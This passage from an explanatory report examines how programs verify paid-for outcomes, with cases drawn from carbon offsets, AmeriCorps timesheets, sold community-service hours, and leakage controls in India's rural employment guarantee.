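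The researchers therefore disagree much more about how many projects helped than about whether the credits were excessive. Part of the disagreement is statistical, because a modest reduction in clearing is hard to detect at one site but easier to detect across many.

### Choosing the land instead of the number

Even when a regulator sets the baseline, sellers can choose what to enrol. California's program compares the carbon in a project's forest with an average for the surrounding region and awards credits for the excess. Much of the first batch of credits is typically for carbon already in the trees when the project begins.

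Regional averages lump together different kinds of forest. Suppose half of a region naturally holds 60 tonnes of carbon per acre and the other half 140, so the average is 100. An owner in the high-carbon half can enrol an ordinary wood, manage it as before, and earn credits for the 40 tonnes an acre above the average. Owners in the low-carbon half stay out. The average is therefore too low for nearly everyone who joins, even though it is accurate for the region, a pattern economists call adverse selection.

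Badgley, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program*, concluded that the program fell far short of its climate claims for this kind of reason. *Using remote sensing to quantify the additional climate benefits* reports their estimate of average over-crediting as nearly 30 percent. That is far below the excess in the tropical projects, perhaps because sellers in California can only choose the land, while sellers in the tropical projects can also write the forecast.

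Energy projects have a similar weakness. *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026) describes the two usual ways to test additionality under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations offset scheme. Investment analysis tests whether the project would have been profitable without credits, and barrier analysis tests whether some obstacle would have stopped it. The developer knows the answers better than the reviewer and has a reason to make the project look unprofitable. *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), a review of the evidence, notes that many renewable energy projects in China and India would probably have gone ahead without the credits.

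### Taking the forecast away from the seller

Verra's revised method, VM0048, no longer lets developers choose a reference area, so they can't raise their baseline by picking a more threatened forest for comparison. As Verra's *REDD has never been easy* explains, Verra now forecasts forest clearing for a whole jurisdiction, such as a Brazilian state, and uses maps of deforestation risk to allocate a share to each project.

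The change has been slow and will cost sellers a lot. Verra released the method in late 2023, and as of April 2026 the first credits under it were only about to appear, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026). Verra's transition rules require existing projects to switch at their next verification once the map for their region has been available for six months. But Verra did not expect to release even provisional data for Kenya and Zambia until early 2027, according to its *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead*.

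Fontes, Silva and Platts, of the ratings firm BeZero, examined provisional maps for four Brazilian states and expect projects there to receive substantially fewer credits. Some projects could become unviable unless prices rise. They also warn that the maps miss local differences in land governance and in the causes of clearing. Pankhurst's master's thesis, *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, also finds that jurisdictional baselines give lower and more appropriate estimates.

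A neutral party's forecast can still be wrong, because a new road or a fall in beef prices may change what would have happened without the project. Swinfield and colleagues therefore want certifiers to issue credits only after comparing the project with what happened in similar forests. But West and colleagues note that suitable comparison forests may not exist, or may disappear during a long project, and that someone could deliberately degrade them to make the project look better. Payment would also come later, which is a problem for projects that need money for rangers now.

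### Paid work and borrowed donors

Service programs can also pay for work that would have happened anyway. AmeriCorps, the US national service agency, funds organisations to take on members who serve the public, and members who complete their hours earn money for college or student loans. Denver Public Schools used an AmeriCorps grant to give struggling pupils extra academic help. AmeriCorps OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), from the agency's inspector general, found that the district had enrolled 485 teachers and other staff as members and let them count their paid working time as service hours.

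State investigators reviewing the 2017-18 school year found that Denver Public Schools routinely recruited AmeriCorps members from its list of existing classroom aides. The aides' duties did not change, according to Chalkbeat's *AmeriCorps ‘volunteers’ in Denver schools were district employees, investigation finds*. In 2022 the district paid $2.1 million to settle the federal case and took on about $614,000 in unpaid education awards, without admitting liability, according to Denver7's *Denver Public Schools pays $2.1 million to settle allegations*.

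Unlike the owner of a safe forest, the district broke the rules of its grant, and the inspector general found that it had falsely certified the awards. But the aides worked the hours on their timesheets, and an inspector who visited a classroom would have found the aide working with the pupils. The pupils did not get the additional help that the grant was supposed to buy.

This baseline was much easier to establish than a forest's because the district's payroll showed who already worked there. A funder could compare the member list with the payroll before paying. A match would show whose hours to ask about, but it would not prove abuse, since an aide might tutor pupils in the evenings as a volunteer. The state investigators, who started from a complaint, had to interview 16 members and 14 supervisors and read job descriptions and timesheets.

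A donation that is additional at one blood drive may not be additional overall, because the donor might have given at another drive anyway. *Will There Be Blood?* (Lacetera, Macis and Slonim, 2012) used data from nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. It found that rewards increased donations, and more valuable rewards increased them further, without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give. But a substantial part of the increase came from people who left neighbouring drives that offered no reward, and this displacement also grew with the value of the reward.

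Suppose a gift card brings 20 extra donors to a blood drive, but 8 of them would otherwise have given blood across town. The region gains only 12 donors. If the cards and staff time cost $600 in all, each additional donor costs $50, not the $30 that the organiser would calculate from the drive's own count. Every donor gave blood, and no one at the drive has the information to notice the problem. To detect it, the blood service has to compare totals across an area large enough to include the drives that people left.

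### What the remedies cost

Whole-holding enrolment, which requires owners to enrol all their land, works when they would otherwise enrol only the parts they didn't plan to clear. It requires a map of all the land each participant owns, and it deters some people who would have protected part of their land. It makes no difference with owners who never planned to clear any land, so it would not have fixed Costa Rica's program, where deforestation was already very low. A volunteering scheme could copy the idea by paying only for hours above a person's previous total, but that would pay the least to people who had volunteered the most.

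Targeting by risk reduces payments to owners who had no plans to clear. In the example of 100 parcels, a government that could identify and exclude 60 of the safe ones would spend $2,000 to save 10 parcels, or $200 each. If it also mistakenly excluded three of the 10, it would spend $1,850, which is still only about $264 for each of the remaining seven. The government has to pay for data and a model, and explain to careful owners why neighbours who are more likely to clear get the money. Some owners may clear a little land to look risky. Assessing risk only from satellite images taken before the program's announcement would prevent this in the first round, but not in later ones.

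In an auction, owners name the price they would accept. This can lower the bill, but the lowest bids tend to come from owners who give up nothing. Suppose the 90 owners of safe parcels would accept $5 and the other 10 would need $45. A government that took the 50 lowest bids would save no forest. If it accepted all 100 bids, it would pay $900, or $90 per parcel saved. But owners who expect this will raise their bids, and if everyone asks for $45, the cost per parcel saved goes back up to $450. An auction therefore needs a measure of risk alongside the price. Izquierdo-Tort and colleagues mention market mechanisms and risk prediction as more sophisticated alternatives to their contract, but their trial tested neither.

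Control groups measure additionality directly. A program with more eligible applicants than it can fund can choose among them by lottery and follow both the winners and the losers. Mexico's program has always had too many applicants, so a lottery there would not turn away more people than the budget already does. The government would have to give up ranking applicants by merit or need, and pay to monitor land it isn't protecting. It would also need far more than 64 owners for a precise answer, and comparison areas far enough away that clearing does not move into them. The result would be an average, such as one parcel saved in ten. That is enough to decide whether the program is worth its price, but it would not identify which owners had changed their plans.

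## When the certifier gains from signing: community-service hours

Even a program that pays only for additional hours needs someone to confirm the hours took place. In community service, the certifier usually works for the organisation that hosted the volunteer, and often has a reason to credit more hours than the volunteer worked.

The court in Amarillo, Texas, gives offenders ordered to do community service a log and a list of approved charities, according to the City of Amarillo's *Community Service Agencies List for Ages 18 and Older* (2026). The offender chooses a charity, does the work and returns the completed log. If the charity is not on the list, the court verifies its nonprofit status before the service begins. That check can rule out a fake charity, but it doesn't show whether the offender worked the hours recorded in the log.

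The offender gains most from a false entry, which can replace weeks of work and may prevent a fine or a jail term. The charity's supervisor can sell the signature, or give it away to keep a useful volunteer or avoid an argument. These two are the only people who know the entry is false, and both are content with it. The probation officer can close a file by accepting the form, while checking it would only add work. The loss falls on people like a food bank's clients, who probably never knew the food bank was owed any hours.

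A university that runs a service program may sign the timesheets that earn its students an education award, while relying on the funder of that award for its own grant.

### The trade in signed forms

In July 2026, officers in Wichita County, Texas, arrested the head of a charity called CHARM North Texas on nine counts of tampering with a governmental record. The case has not gone beyond charges. According to the sheriff's affidavit, as summarised in *The Tangled Web of Making Donations to Complete Court-Ordered Community Service* (Cravens, 2026), the charity's head charged probationers $12 an hour, with a minimum of ten hours, and reported work they had not done. The charity's agreement with the authorities expressly forbade asking for money in exchange for hours.

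The investigation began when a probationer told her probation officer about the payments. A deputy then obtained records going back to January 2020 and found that many listed people as working at Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to housebound people. Both local branches told the deputy they did not take probationers. One form credited a man with five hours there on Saturday, 16 August 2025, but Meals on Wheels did not operate on Saturdays.

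A 2021 Georgia case involves similar charges. According to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *Marietta Man Arrested for False Statements and Writings* (2021), the founder of Alliance of Dreams, an Atlanta housing charity, took cash for documents crediting defendants with service they had not performed. The bureau arrested him on one felony count. Its spokesman said he had supplied false documents for at least nine months, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta nonprofit founder exchanged community service hours for cash, GBI says* (2021).

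Two other cases ended in convictions. One involved an Illinois florist who created a charity, Flowers for Heroes, that sold letters certifying completed hours. In April 2017 a judge sentenced him to two and a half years of probation and 25 days in the sheriff's work program, according to *Consequences for faking community service* (2019), a post on volunteering specialist Jayne Cravens's Coyote Communications blog. The probation department had registered Flowers for Heroes as a place to serve, so a clerk who looked it up would have found nothing wrong.

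The other seller was the founder of the Caffeine Awareness Association, which offered community-service certificates online to customers in all 50 states. Customers bought e-books about caffeine addiction and took a test, and reportedly received a certificate even if their answers were wrong. Reading the e-books and taking the test did nothing for anyone else. An account linked to the websites held about $200,000, according to the ABA Journal's *E-book author and her group charged in community-service scam*. The founder first pleaded not guilty but later admitted a false-filing felony, as Cravens notes in Coyote Communications' *What are the consequences of allowing court-ordered volunteers to make a donation*. The filing charge concerned one person's certificate, although prosecutors thought the scheme might be widespread.

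Some courts openly accept money in place of community service. According to the county's *Community Service Restitution (CSR)*, judges in Tarrant County, Texas, can let probationers donate to a local food bank instead, with each hour valued at the legal minimum wage. Cravens objects that people who can't afford to donate still have to work. That is a good objection to the policy, but the record is true and a judge has agreed to the exchange. A charity that takes cash and reports hours secretly makes that decision for the judge.

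Other courts refuse whole categories of service. The City of Austin Municipal Court's *Adult Community Service Locations* (2024) rules out online programs and purchased hours. Coyote Communications reports that the municipal court in Kirkland, Washington, has also refused hours served for a relative, for a past or present employer, or at an agency the offender helps to manage. Kirkland's relationship rule is a sensible one to copy because it addresses the certifier's motive. A clerk can apply it by asking one question, though an offender can lie in reply.

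The ban on online service is cruder, because it also excludes people who transcribe old letters for archives. Cravens suggests accepting such work if the volunteer provides a shared log, time-stamped photographs and screenshots for the court to spot-check, and argues that faking these records would take as long as doing the work. That argument is weaker now because, as Cravens warns, AI can fake a volunteer's written reflections in seconds, and it could presumably fill in a log just as fast. A court would do better to ask the archive whether it received the transcription.

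### AmeriCorps timesheets

In the AmeriCorps cases, universities and public agencies certified the hours that earned participants an education award. In Denver, the school district's staff had worked the hours recorded on their timesheets, but in North Carolina the government disputed whether the hours had been worked.

Two universities and the state's volunteering commission agreed in 2021 to pay $842,500 to settle the North Carolina case. In *United States Reaches $842,500 Settlement with Two Public Universities*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of North Carolina describes allegations that the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and East Carolina University certified 16-hour days at sites that mostly kept school hours, and took "mere seconds" to approve hours claimed on weekends and holidays. Chapel Hill paid $375,000 and East Carolina $140,000, so only $515,000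 of the total concerned members' hours. The commission paid the other $327,500 over its own employees' salaries. All three denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, and no court ruled on the claims.

An earlier audit, the CNCS Office of Inspector General's *Agreed-Upon Procedures of Corporation for National and Community Service Grants* (2019), sampled 62 members at the two universities. One Chapel Hill member recorded 13 consecutive days of 12 or 13 hours on her timesheets near the end of her term and finished with 1,701 hours, when the award required 1,700. An East Carolina member recorded exactly the 300 hours needed for a smaller award, including 174 on weekends, holidays or days when the site was closed.

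The accountants questioned such hours if the timesheet did not describe the work, but they did not prove the hours were false. Chapel Hill's staff said the first member had year-end work to finish and was adding hours she had failed to report earlier. The federal agency pointed out that members often catch up at the end of a term after illness or bad weather. East Carolina later produced documents for some of the disputed hours, including a Saturday shift from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m.

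Two years later, the inspector general's investigators reached the firmer conclusion that program officials had not reviewed timesheets properly and that falsely certified hours had earned members awards they were not entitled to (AmeriCorps OIG, *North Carolina Commission on Volunteerism and Community Service, University of North Carolina*, 2021). The universities denied this too.

The evidence from Vermont is more direct, because some timesheet changes came weeks after the service had ended. AmeriCorps OIG's *AmeriCorps Disallowed Education Awards Due to Improper Timesheet Alterations* (2024) describes a program director in Burlington who told five members to alter timesheets that had already been approved. The changes raised their hours to the minimum for an award. AmeriCorps disallowed all five awards and recovered $15,200.50, which included part of one member's living allowance.

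The inspector general proposed requiring programs to get permission before amending a timesheet more than 30 days old. AmeriCorps refused to make this a national rule, but Vermont's commission adopted it. The rule seems worth having, since honest corrections that late should be uncommon, but it would not stop a director who pads the hours as members record them.

Delaware's parks division shortened the terms of some AmeriCorps members who were leaving early, so that the hours they had already served were enough to earn an education award. It also certified hours that members had not served or had entered twice, according to AmeriCorps OIG's *AmeriCorps Disallows Over $110,000 in Education Awards Based Upon Improper Timesheets* (2025). AmeriCorps disallowed $111,369 in awards but accepted one shortened term because the member had developed a medical condition.

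The inspector general also wanted to disallow $106,510 in matching funds that had paid the two managers responsible for timesheets and certification. AmeriCorps declined, reasoning that the managers had overseen the work badly but spent their time on permitted activities. A penalty on the division's budget would have given other certifiers a stronger reason to read what they sign.

### Why recorded hours pile up at a threshold

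In 2016-17, the North Carolina members could earn $5,775 for 1,700 hours, $2,888 for 900 or $1,222 for 300. A full-time member who finishes an ordinary term with 1,690 genuine hours earns no award, so inventing ten more is worth $5,775. A member with 1,200 would have to invent 500, which is much harder to hide, and a member with 1,750 doesn't need to invent any. Padding is therefore most tempting for members whose true total is just below the threshold, and it moves their recorded total to the threshold or just above it.

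Economists call this clustering "bunching." To measure it, they count how many people have each recorded total, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the threshold, and extend the curve across it. If the curve predicts ten members between 1,700 and 1,719 hours and the records contain 24, the excess is 14. There should also be a matching gap just below 1,700. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers know which payments trigger alerts, gives the method's two assumptions. The first is that people shift their totals in one direction and by a limited amount. The second is that the counts far from the threshold are a good guide to what the counts near it would otherwise have been.

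The method works best with many records. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) applied it to Colombian public purchasing and found about seven times as many contracts just below the small-purchase threshold as a smooth curve would predict. The excess was below the threshold because officials wanted to stay under it, whereas people in a service program want to reach the threshold, so the excess records should be above it.

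The pattern is easy to see in the North Carolina audit, though the audit is far too small for a fitted curve. Its tables list 49 service terms with questioned hours. In 25 of them, the recorded total was exactly the required minimum or no more than five hours over it. Only five totals fell short of the minimum, all by at least 79 hours. After the accountants removed the questioned hours, 35 of the 44 totals that had reached the minimum dropped below it (or 34, because two tables disagree about one member).

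These were all members whose timesheets the accountants had already picked out, so the figures can't show how common padding was. Honest members' totals also bunch just above the minimum, because someone who has agreed to serve 1,700 hours may well stop at 1,701, and someone with 1,690 has a good reason to come in on a Saturday. Bunching shows that the threshold influenced the totals, but an auditor still has to find out whether it changed the hours worked or only the hours recorded. The best place to start is the last few days before a member reached the minimum, particularly if someone other than the supervisor was there and can be asked.

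A threshold can also magnify the effect of an auditor's mistake. One Chapel Hill member recorded 1,734 hours, and the accountants questioned 35 of them, which left 1,699. With one more documented hour, the member would have met the threshold.

The payer could remove the threshold by paying for each hour. At the same average rate, about $3.40, ten invented hours would bring in $34. But every member would then gain a little by rounding up, and false hours would no longer cluster around the threshold, where an auditor might notice them. Members would also have less reason to stay until the end of the school year, which matters to a pupil who has got used to a tutor.

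### Favours and threats

Certifiers can falsify records even when nobody bribes them. A program in Mumbai gave pupils grain for each month in which they attended more than 80 percent of school days. *Grain inflation* (Linden and Shastry, 2012) found that teachers manipulated the attendance records. In a month with 25 school days, a child who attended 19 would need only two false entries to qualify. Teachers inflated attendance more for girls, better students and pupils from lower castes, and less for Muslim pupils.

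A teacher who adds two days for a hungry child may see it as kindness, and an investigator looking for bribes would miss it. The child gets fed, but the program was also supposed to encourage attendance, and a pupil who can rely on the teacher has less reason to come. The favours were unequal too, so two children with the same attendance could have different chances of getting grain.

In Argentina, the worry was that certifiers would use their power against participants. Potenciar Trabajo, a national program, paid people half the minimum wage for half a day's work in community projects or for finishing school. Social organisations and municipalities ran the projects and certified who had taken part. Someone who did the work could therefore still lose the income if they fell out with an organiser.

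The government recognised this risk. The Ministerio de Desarrollo Social's *Carta de Derechos y Obligaciones* (2022) told participants that nobody in a certifying unit could demand money from them under threat or require them to join political activities. The Ministerio Público Fiscal's *Requerimiento de Elevacion a Juicio* (2025) later alleged crimes in the program and requested the trial of members of two social organisations, Polo Obrero and Barrios de Pie. In April 2025 a federal judge sent Eduardo Belliboni, the leader of Polo Obrero, to trial on charges of defrauding the program and extorting beneficiaries, according to Noticias Argentinas' *Potenciar Trabajo*. That order is not a finding of guilt. It is well established that organisations with their own political aims had the power to certify people's work, but not how many of them abused it.

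Extortion is difficult to find because attendance records can be accurate even when an organiser takes a share of the participants' wages. The ministry tried to bypass the certifiers with a compulsory in-person survey, the *Operativo de relevamiento a los titulares del Programa Nacional* (2022), which asked participants about their work and circumstances. Such a survey can expose participants who don't exist or have never heard of the project, but it is less likely to expose threats, because people who still depend on the organisation have good reason to keep quiet.

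A new government cited weak controls as one reason for replacing the program with Volver al Trabajo. Bogani, in *Perspectivas de la actual política de empleo en la Argentina*, argues that the new measures seem aimed more at cutting spending and at political control of vulnerable groups.

### What caught the false entries, and what would slip through

Calling the person who supposedly signed a form takes little effort, and it works well when the participant forged the signature. A town justice in Chester, New York, became suspicious of a man's forms and checked whether he had done the service. The man later pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a $250 fine, according to Coyote Communications. But a certifier who sold the signature will confirm it. The Texas deputy learned more by calling Meals on Wheels, which had nothing to gain from the entries. Courts could do the same routinely by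 asking where each shift took place and contacting somebody there other than the signer. This would still miss a charity that invents hours on its own premises.

Checking dates against a calendar exposed the Saturday entry in Texas and the holiday hours in North Carolina. Software can run this check on every timesheet for almost nothing, but it can't detect a false shift on an ordinary workday, which a careful cheat will choose. The check also flags honest weekend work, so programs should ask about a flagged entry before anyone loses an award.

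Tip-offs started the Texas case, and an allegation started the Vermont case. Such reports can expose fraud even when the paperwork looks perfect, but only if someone is willing to talk. A person who bought a certificate would have to admit deceiving the court, and a volunteer whose friendly supervisor rounded up the hours has no reason to report it. Courts might hear from more buyers if they let those who come forward serve their hours again without a further penalty.

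Investigators can also pose as customers, which gives them direct evidence against anyone who sells to strangers without needing a real buyer to confess. This doesn't work against a teacher or supervisor who only does favours for people they know.

Electronic approval systems record how long a supervisor spent on each timesheet. Approvals that take seconds are good evidence of carelessness, but a supervisor who knows that approvals are timed can leave the page open without reading it.

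Reviewing all the paperwork can catch more, but it costs far more. Chapel Hill reviewed more than 900,000 pages in response to the federal investigation, according to Chapelboro's *UNC Included in Settlement Over Alleged False Claims for Federal Grant Funding*. Its settlement came to about 42 cents per page reviewed. A search on that scale only makes sense after a cheaper check has found something, or when the case is likely to deter other certifiers.

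The payer must also be willing to act on what it finds. A 2024 audit of YouthBuild USA, a large AmeriCorps grantee, found that over $520,000 in costs and about $3 million not yet paid to members were based on timekeeping that broke the rules. AmeriCorps declined to act on those sums, and its inspector general warned that this would increase the risk of fraud, according to AmeriCorps OIG's *Press Releases*. The warning is reasonable, because grantees have little reason to follow timekeeping rules if breaking them has no consequences. But members with bad timesheets may still have done the work, and withholding the $3 million would probably have punished many who had.

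## Checking attendance: India's rural public works

In India's rural job guarantee, local officials certify other people's work, as grantees do in AmeriCorps. The officials have usually kept the money from false entries themselves, whereas the education awards from padded AmeriCorps timesheets went to members. Economists have studied this problem in India with household surveys and two randomized trials, one covering 19 million people and the other 33 million.

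### From a day's digging to a wage

India's rural work guarantee began with the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act (MGNREGA) of 2005. A rural household whose adults were willing to do unskilled manual work could get a job card and ask for up to 100 days of work a year. If officials found them no work within 15 days, the state owed them an unemployment allowance, according to the Indian news site BOOM. The VB-G RAM G Act, which replaced MGNREGA in July 2026, keeps this design but raises the 100-day limit. Officials must pay wages weekly, or at the latest 15 days after the muster roll closes, and must compensate workers for delays, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026).

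In practice, officials have rationed the work. *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) estimates that in Bihar, a poor northern state, 77 percent of households that wanted the work in 2009-10 could not get it. A false entry can therefore take a job from a neighbour as well as a wage from the government.

Several records connect a request for work to a payment, and different people control them.

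| Step | Record | Who usually controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Job card | Village council | A card for a household that doesn't exist |
| Attendance and output | Muster roll, photographs, amount of work done | Worksite supervisor | A false name, extra days, or a genuine worker missing from the list |
| Wage list | Muster roll data in the state's computer system | Council or subdistrict office | A late or missing entry that holds up the wage |
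| Payment | Bank or post office account | The worker, or whoever holds the passbook | A bribe, or cash that never reaches the worker |

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) gives an example of a worker who has earned 100 rupees. The supervisor reports 150, hands over 90 and keeps the other 60 of the government's 150 rupees. Of those 60 rupees, 50 come from over-reporting the work and 10 from underpaying the worker.

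The two extreme forms of over-reporting are ghost workers, who do not exist, and quasi-ghosts, who are real villagers listed on the muster roll but given neither work nor pay. Niehaus and Sukhtankar had earlier found that over-reporting was the most common kind of leakage. Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that this is because the money comes from distant taxpayers and the villager may never find out, whereas an underpaid worker knows roughly what the wage should have been and can complain.

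### Comparing the record with workers' memories

Imbert and Papp (2011) and Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2013) measured leakage in the scheme by comparing official payments with what households received. Niehaus and Sukhtankar pioneered a version in which investigators look for people listed in the public database, so they can also find names that don't belong to real people.

Banerjee and colleagues made a similar comparison in Bihar in 2013. The number of households that reported working was 59 percent of the number in the official database for the same period. Because this figure counts households rather than rupees, it doesn't show what share of the money was lost. A separate statewide survey in 2009-10 put the loss at 20 to 30 percent of funds. On average, village council heads estimated that program officials took 21 to 30 percent of spending as informal "taxes".

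The obvious weakness of these surveys is that they rely on memory. The Bihar survey, conducted between May and July 2013, asked people about work as far back as July 2012. In Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, Muralidharan and colleagues reduced the problem by interviewing people roughly ten weeks after the work and looking at their job cards with them.

A less obvious problem nearly hid the leakage in Andhra Pradesh. Many households had more than one job card, but the survey compared a household's earnings with the payments on only one. Suppose a household has two cards, each showing 100 rupees of official payments, and actually received 140 rupees. It seems to have received 40 rupees more than the government paid if researchers count only one card, when in fact 60 of the 200 rupees are missing. The simple comparison gave an impossible average leakage of minus 20 rupees a week. The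 researchers estimated that households with any cards had 1.9 on average, and after correcting for this they put leakage at 30.7 percent. Because this correction can affect a leakage figure more than the interviews do, it helps to know how researchers handled duplicate cards.

### Fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh

From 2010, Andhra Pradesh changed how workers in eight districts collected their wages. Before then, workers needed a job card and a passbook to collect their wages at a post office, and many gave these documents to the Field Assistant who ran the worksite. He withdrew their cash in bulk and brought it back to the village, so he controlled both the attendance record and the money.

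Under the new system, a bank's agent paid workers in their village. The worker inserted a smartcard into a reader and scanned one of ten fingers, chosen at random. If the scan matched the fingerprint on the card, the agent paid the cash and the worker got a printed receipt. The state wanted the agents to be local women who were not related to village officials, but it could not always find them.

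Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state to decide by lottery when each subdistrict would get the new system. It went first to 112 subdistricts and last to 45, more than two years later. Another 139 converted in between, which gave the researchers time to survey the first group before the last one changed. They sampled households in 880 village council areas and compared the households' answers with the official payments.

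Households in the early subdistricts earned 35 rupees a week more from the program, a rise of 24 percent, while government spending did not change noticeably. Leakage fell from 30.7 to 18 percent, but this finding is less certain than the rise in earnings. The correction for multiple job cards makes the leakage percentages less precise, and a difference that large would turn up by chance about one time in nine if the new system had no effect on leakage.

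The pattern of leakage also indicates that officials had been collecting payments in villagers' names. In the comparison subdistricts, 26 percent of the job cards with official payments belonged to real households that said they had received nothing. Smartcards, which required villagers' fingerprints to collect the money, reduced this share by about 8 percentage points.

The officials seem to have been unable to make up for the loss by inventing more workers, because the state capped its spending on the program. Instead, they apparently gave real work to some of the people whose names they had been using. The share of households that did any work in the study period rose by 7 percentage points, from 42 percent.

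The new system hardly affected the number of ghost households. About 11 percent of the sampled households did not exist or had moved away for good, with similar shares in both groups. By the time of the survey, only about half of all payments went to people with smartcards, and the state had chosen not to ban payments to people without them, so payments could still be collected in a ghost's name. But a ban would also have cut off genuine workers who had not yet enrolled or whose fingerprints the reader failed to match. The government accepted some fraud to avoid excluding these workers, which seems right because poor people had already earned the wages.

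Workers also got their money sooner. People in the comparison group waited an average of 34 days after finishing a job, although the law allowed 14. The new system cut this wait by 6 to 10 days, depending on the estimate, and saved workers 22 minutes each time they collected a payment. In villages that had switched to the new system, the wait was shorter even for workers without smartcards, so the local agents probably sped up payment. Leakage fell only among people who had the cards. The comparison between workers with and without cards was not randomized, and people who enrolled may have differed from those who didn't, but it is plausible that closer pay points save time and that fingerprint checks prevent theft.

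Setting up and running the system for the works program cost about $4 million. The researchers estimate that it reduced leakage by $38.5 million a year. They valued the time it saved workers at $4.5 million, which alone would have covered the cost. Nine in ten workers who had used or enrolled for a smartcard preferred the new system, though 60 percent worried that the reader would not work when they came to collect their pay.

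### Money only against a list of names

Bihar's reform changed an earlier step, the state's release of money to village councils. Under the old rules, a council received an advance. When the money ran out, the council certified that it had been spent and asked for more, without having to name the workers. Subdistrict and district officials had to approve each request. The names reached the public database much later, and after six months the average council had entered only about 60 percent of its spending. By the time an auditor checked, a worker might have moved away or forgotten the job.

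The reform required the council to enter each worker's name and wage. The state then automatically released exactly that amount, and nobody in between had to approve it.

In theory, this could have increased theft, because a council official who no longer has to share stolen money with two levels of superiors keeps more of it and so has more reason to steal. But a list of names at the time of payment also makes false claims easier to check, since people still remember the work. Banerjee and colleagues tested which effect was larger.

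The researchers and the state government drew lots among 195 subdistricts in 12 districts. The new system went to 69 subdistricts with 1,033 councils, while 126 subdistricts with 2,034 councils kept the old one. The trial ran from September 2012 to March 2013. It started poorly because the central government froze funds to Bihar until December and council officials then went on strike for two weeks. By April, only 60 percent of the councils assigned to the new system had requested money through it.

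Even so, spending was 24 percent lower in the reformed subdistricts over the seven months, and 31 percent lower once money was flowing normally. To check whether councils had simply given people less work, the researchers surveyed 9,670 households and looked for more than 4,000 of the listed projects on the ground. They found no fall in employment, wages or the number of projects built. Few of the surveyed households had worked for the program, so the survey could have missed a modest fall in employment, but a fall of a quarter would be hard to reconcile with these results.

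The researchers also looked for ghost workers by matching names on job cards with a census of Bihar's households. Among job cards with a single worker, the share with no match was 5 percent lower in the reformed areas. Misspelled names explain some of the missing matches, but they should do so equally in both groups. The fall is too small to account for much of the drop in spending. Most of the savings probably came from officials recording fewer false workdays for real people, which this test cannot detect.

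Program officials had to declare their personal assets, and the median wealth they declared was 14 percent lower in the reformed areas than elsewhere. This is only suggestive, since a corrupt official might well lie on the form, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason why a change in accounting would reduce officials' wealth.

Workers in Bihar gained much less than those in Andhra Pradesh. The savings went to the government. Workers also waited longer for their wages, because council officials had to enter the workers' names before anyone got paid and often had to travel to the subdistrict office to do it.

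The state abruptly stopped the trial after seven months under pressure from program officials. The household survey was unfinished, so the only available figures showed lower spending and slower payments, and officials could argue that the reform was destroying the program. Santhosh Mathew, one of the researchers, had run Bihar's rural development department and helped design the reform, so he was well placed to observe these events but also had an interest in the reform looking good.

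India later introduced a similar system nationwide, with wages going directly to workers' bank accounts. Spending on labour fell by 19 percent in the year a district adopted it and stayed lower for several years. This is some evidence that officials did not quickly find another way to take the money. The researchers had less data on the national rollout than on the trial, so it is less certain that less theft accounted for the whole fall in spending.

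### The attendance app

Both reforms checked payments rather than attendance. To check attendance, the Ministry of Rural Development introduced a phone app, the National Mobile Monitoring System, in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2022. In January 2023, the ministry began requiring two geotagged photographs a day, except on works for individual beneficiaries. Supervisors without a signal could take the photographs offline and upload them later, and local officials could grant exemptions in exceptional circumstances, according to *Discrepancies in NMMS App* (2025), a ministry answer to parliament.

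Supervisors soon learned that they could submit a photograph of almost anything. BOOM reported that a workers' union in Rajasthan, in the north-west, found several muster rolls with the same picture of a green bush instead of the workers. The union had also found pictures of cows and ceilings, and of the same five people at different worksites. Anyone who looked at these pictures would have known that they were useless as evidence, so presumably either nobody with any authority was looking, or those who were had reason to say nothing.

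On 8 July 2025, the ministry wrote to the states about seven kinds of misuse, which Down To Earth reported:

- photographs unrelated to the work
- old photographs in place of live ones
- a different number of people in the picture from the number on the record
- men recorded as women, or the reverse
- the same photograph on several muster rolls
- different workers in the morning and afternoon photographs
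- no afternoon photograph

Some of these are much stronger evidence of fraud than others. It is hard to think of an honest reason to upload last week's photograph as today's. But a worker may be missing from the afternoon photograph because they fell ill at noon, and a supervisor may enter someone's sex incorrectly by mistake.

The ministry then ordered officials to check the app's records by hand, although the app was meant to make them reliable. Village councils had to examine every photograph, while subdistricts rechecked 20 percent, districts 10 percent and states 5 percent. Chakradhar Buddha, a researcher at the advocacy group LibTech India, gives these quotas in The Wire and objects that the ministry provided no extra staff.

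His objection is strongest in the busy season. If each photograph shows ten workers, the 2.28 billion person-days recorded in 2025-26 would have required up to 456 million photographs, or about 1,700 for each council. That averages only about five a day, but Buddha writes that thousands of photographs a day come in during the summer, especially from indigenous areas with a lot of work. An official could spot a bush by glancing through a hundred pictures, but comparing a thousand faces with a list of names is much harder.

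Even with more staff to check every photograph, the council would be checking itself, because it carries out the works and keeps the muster roll. If it approves a false photograph, the chance that at least one higher level looks at it is about 32 percent, assuming that each level chooses photographs at random. If subdistrict officials take a share of the money, as council heads in Bihar suggested some did, only the district and state checks count, and the chance falls to about 15 percent. Whoever looks at the photograph must also recognise it as false.

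Three weeks after its letter, the Ministry of Rural Development told parliament that there had been no reported discrepancies in attendance between the app and the physical muster rolls. This may be true, but agreement between two records is useful evidence only when different people keep them. A supervisor who invents ten workers will enter the same ten in both.

### Genuine workers without a photograph

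The ministry also said in its answer that it knew of no case of lost work or wages because of the app, and that the national complaints portal had received 95 complaints about the app, 47 of them from Bihar. But 95 complaints in a program of this size mostly suggests that few workers use the portal. Fewer than one in three people in rural India had internet access, according to a report that BOOM cites, and women had less access than men.

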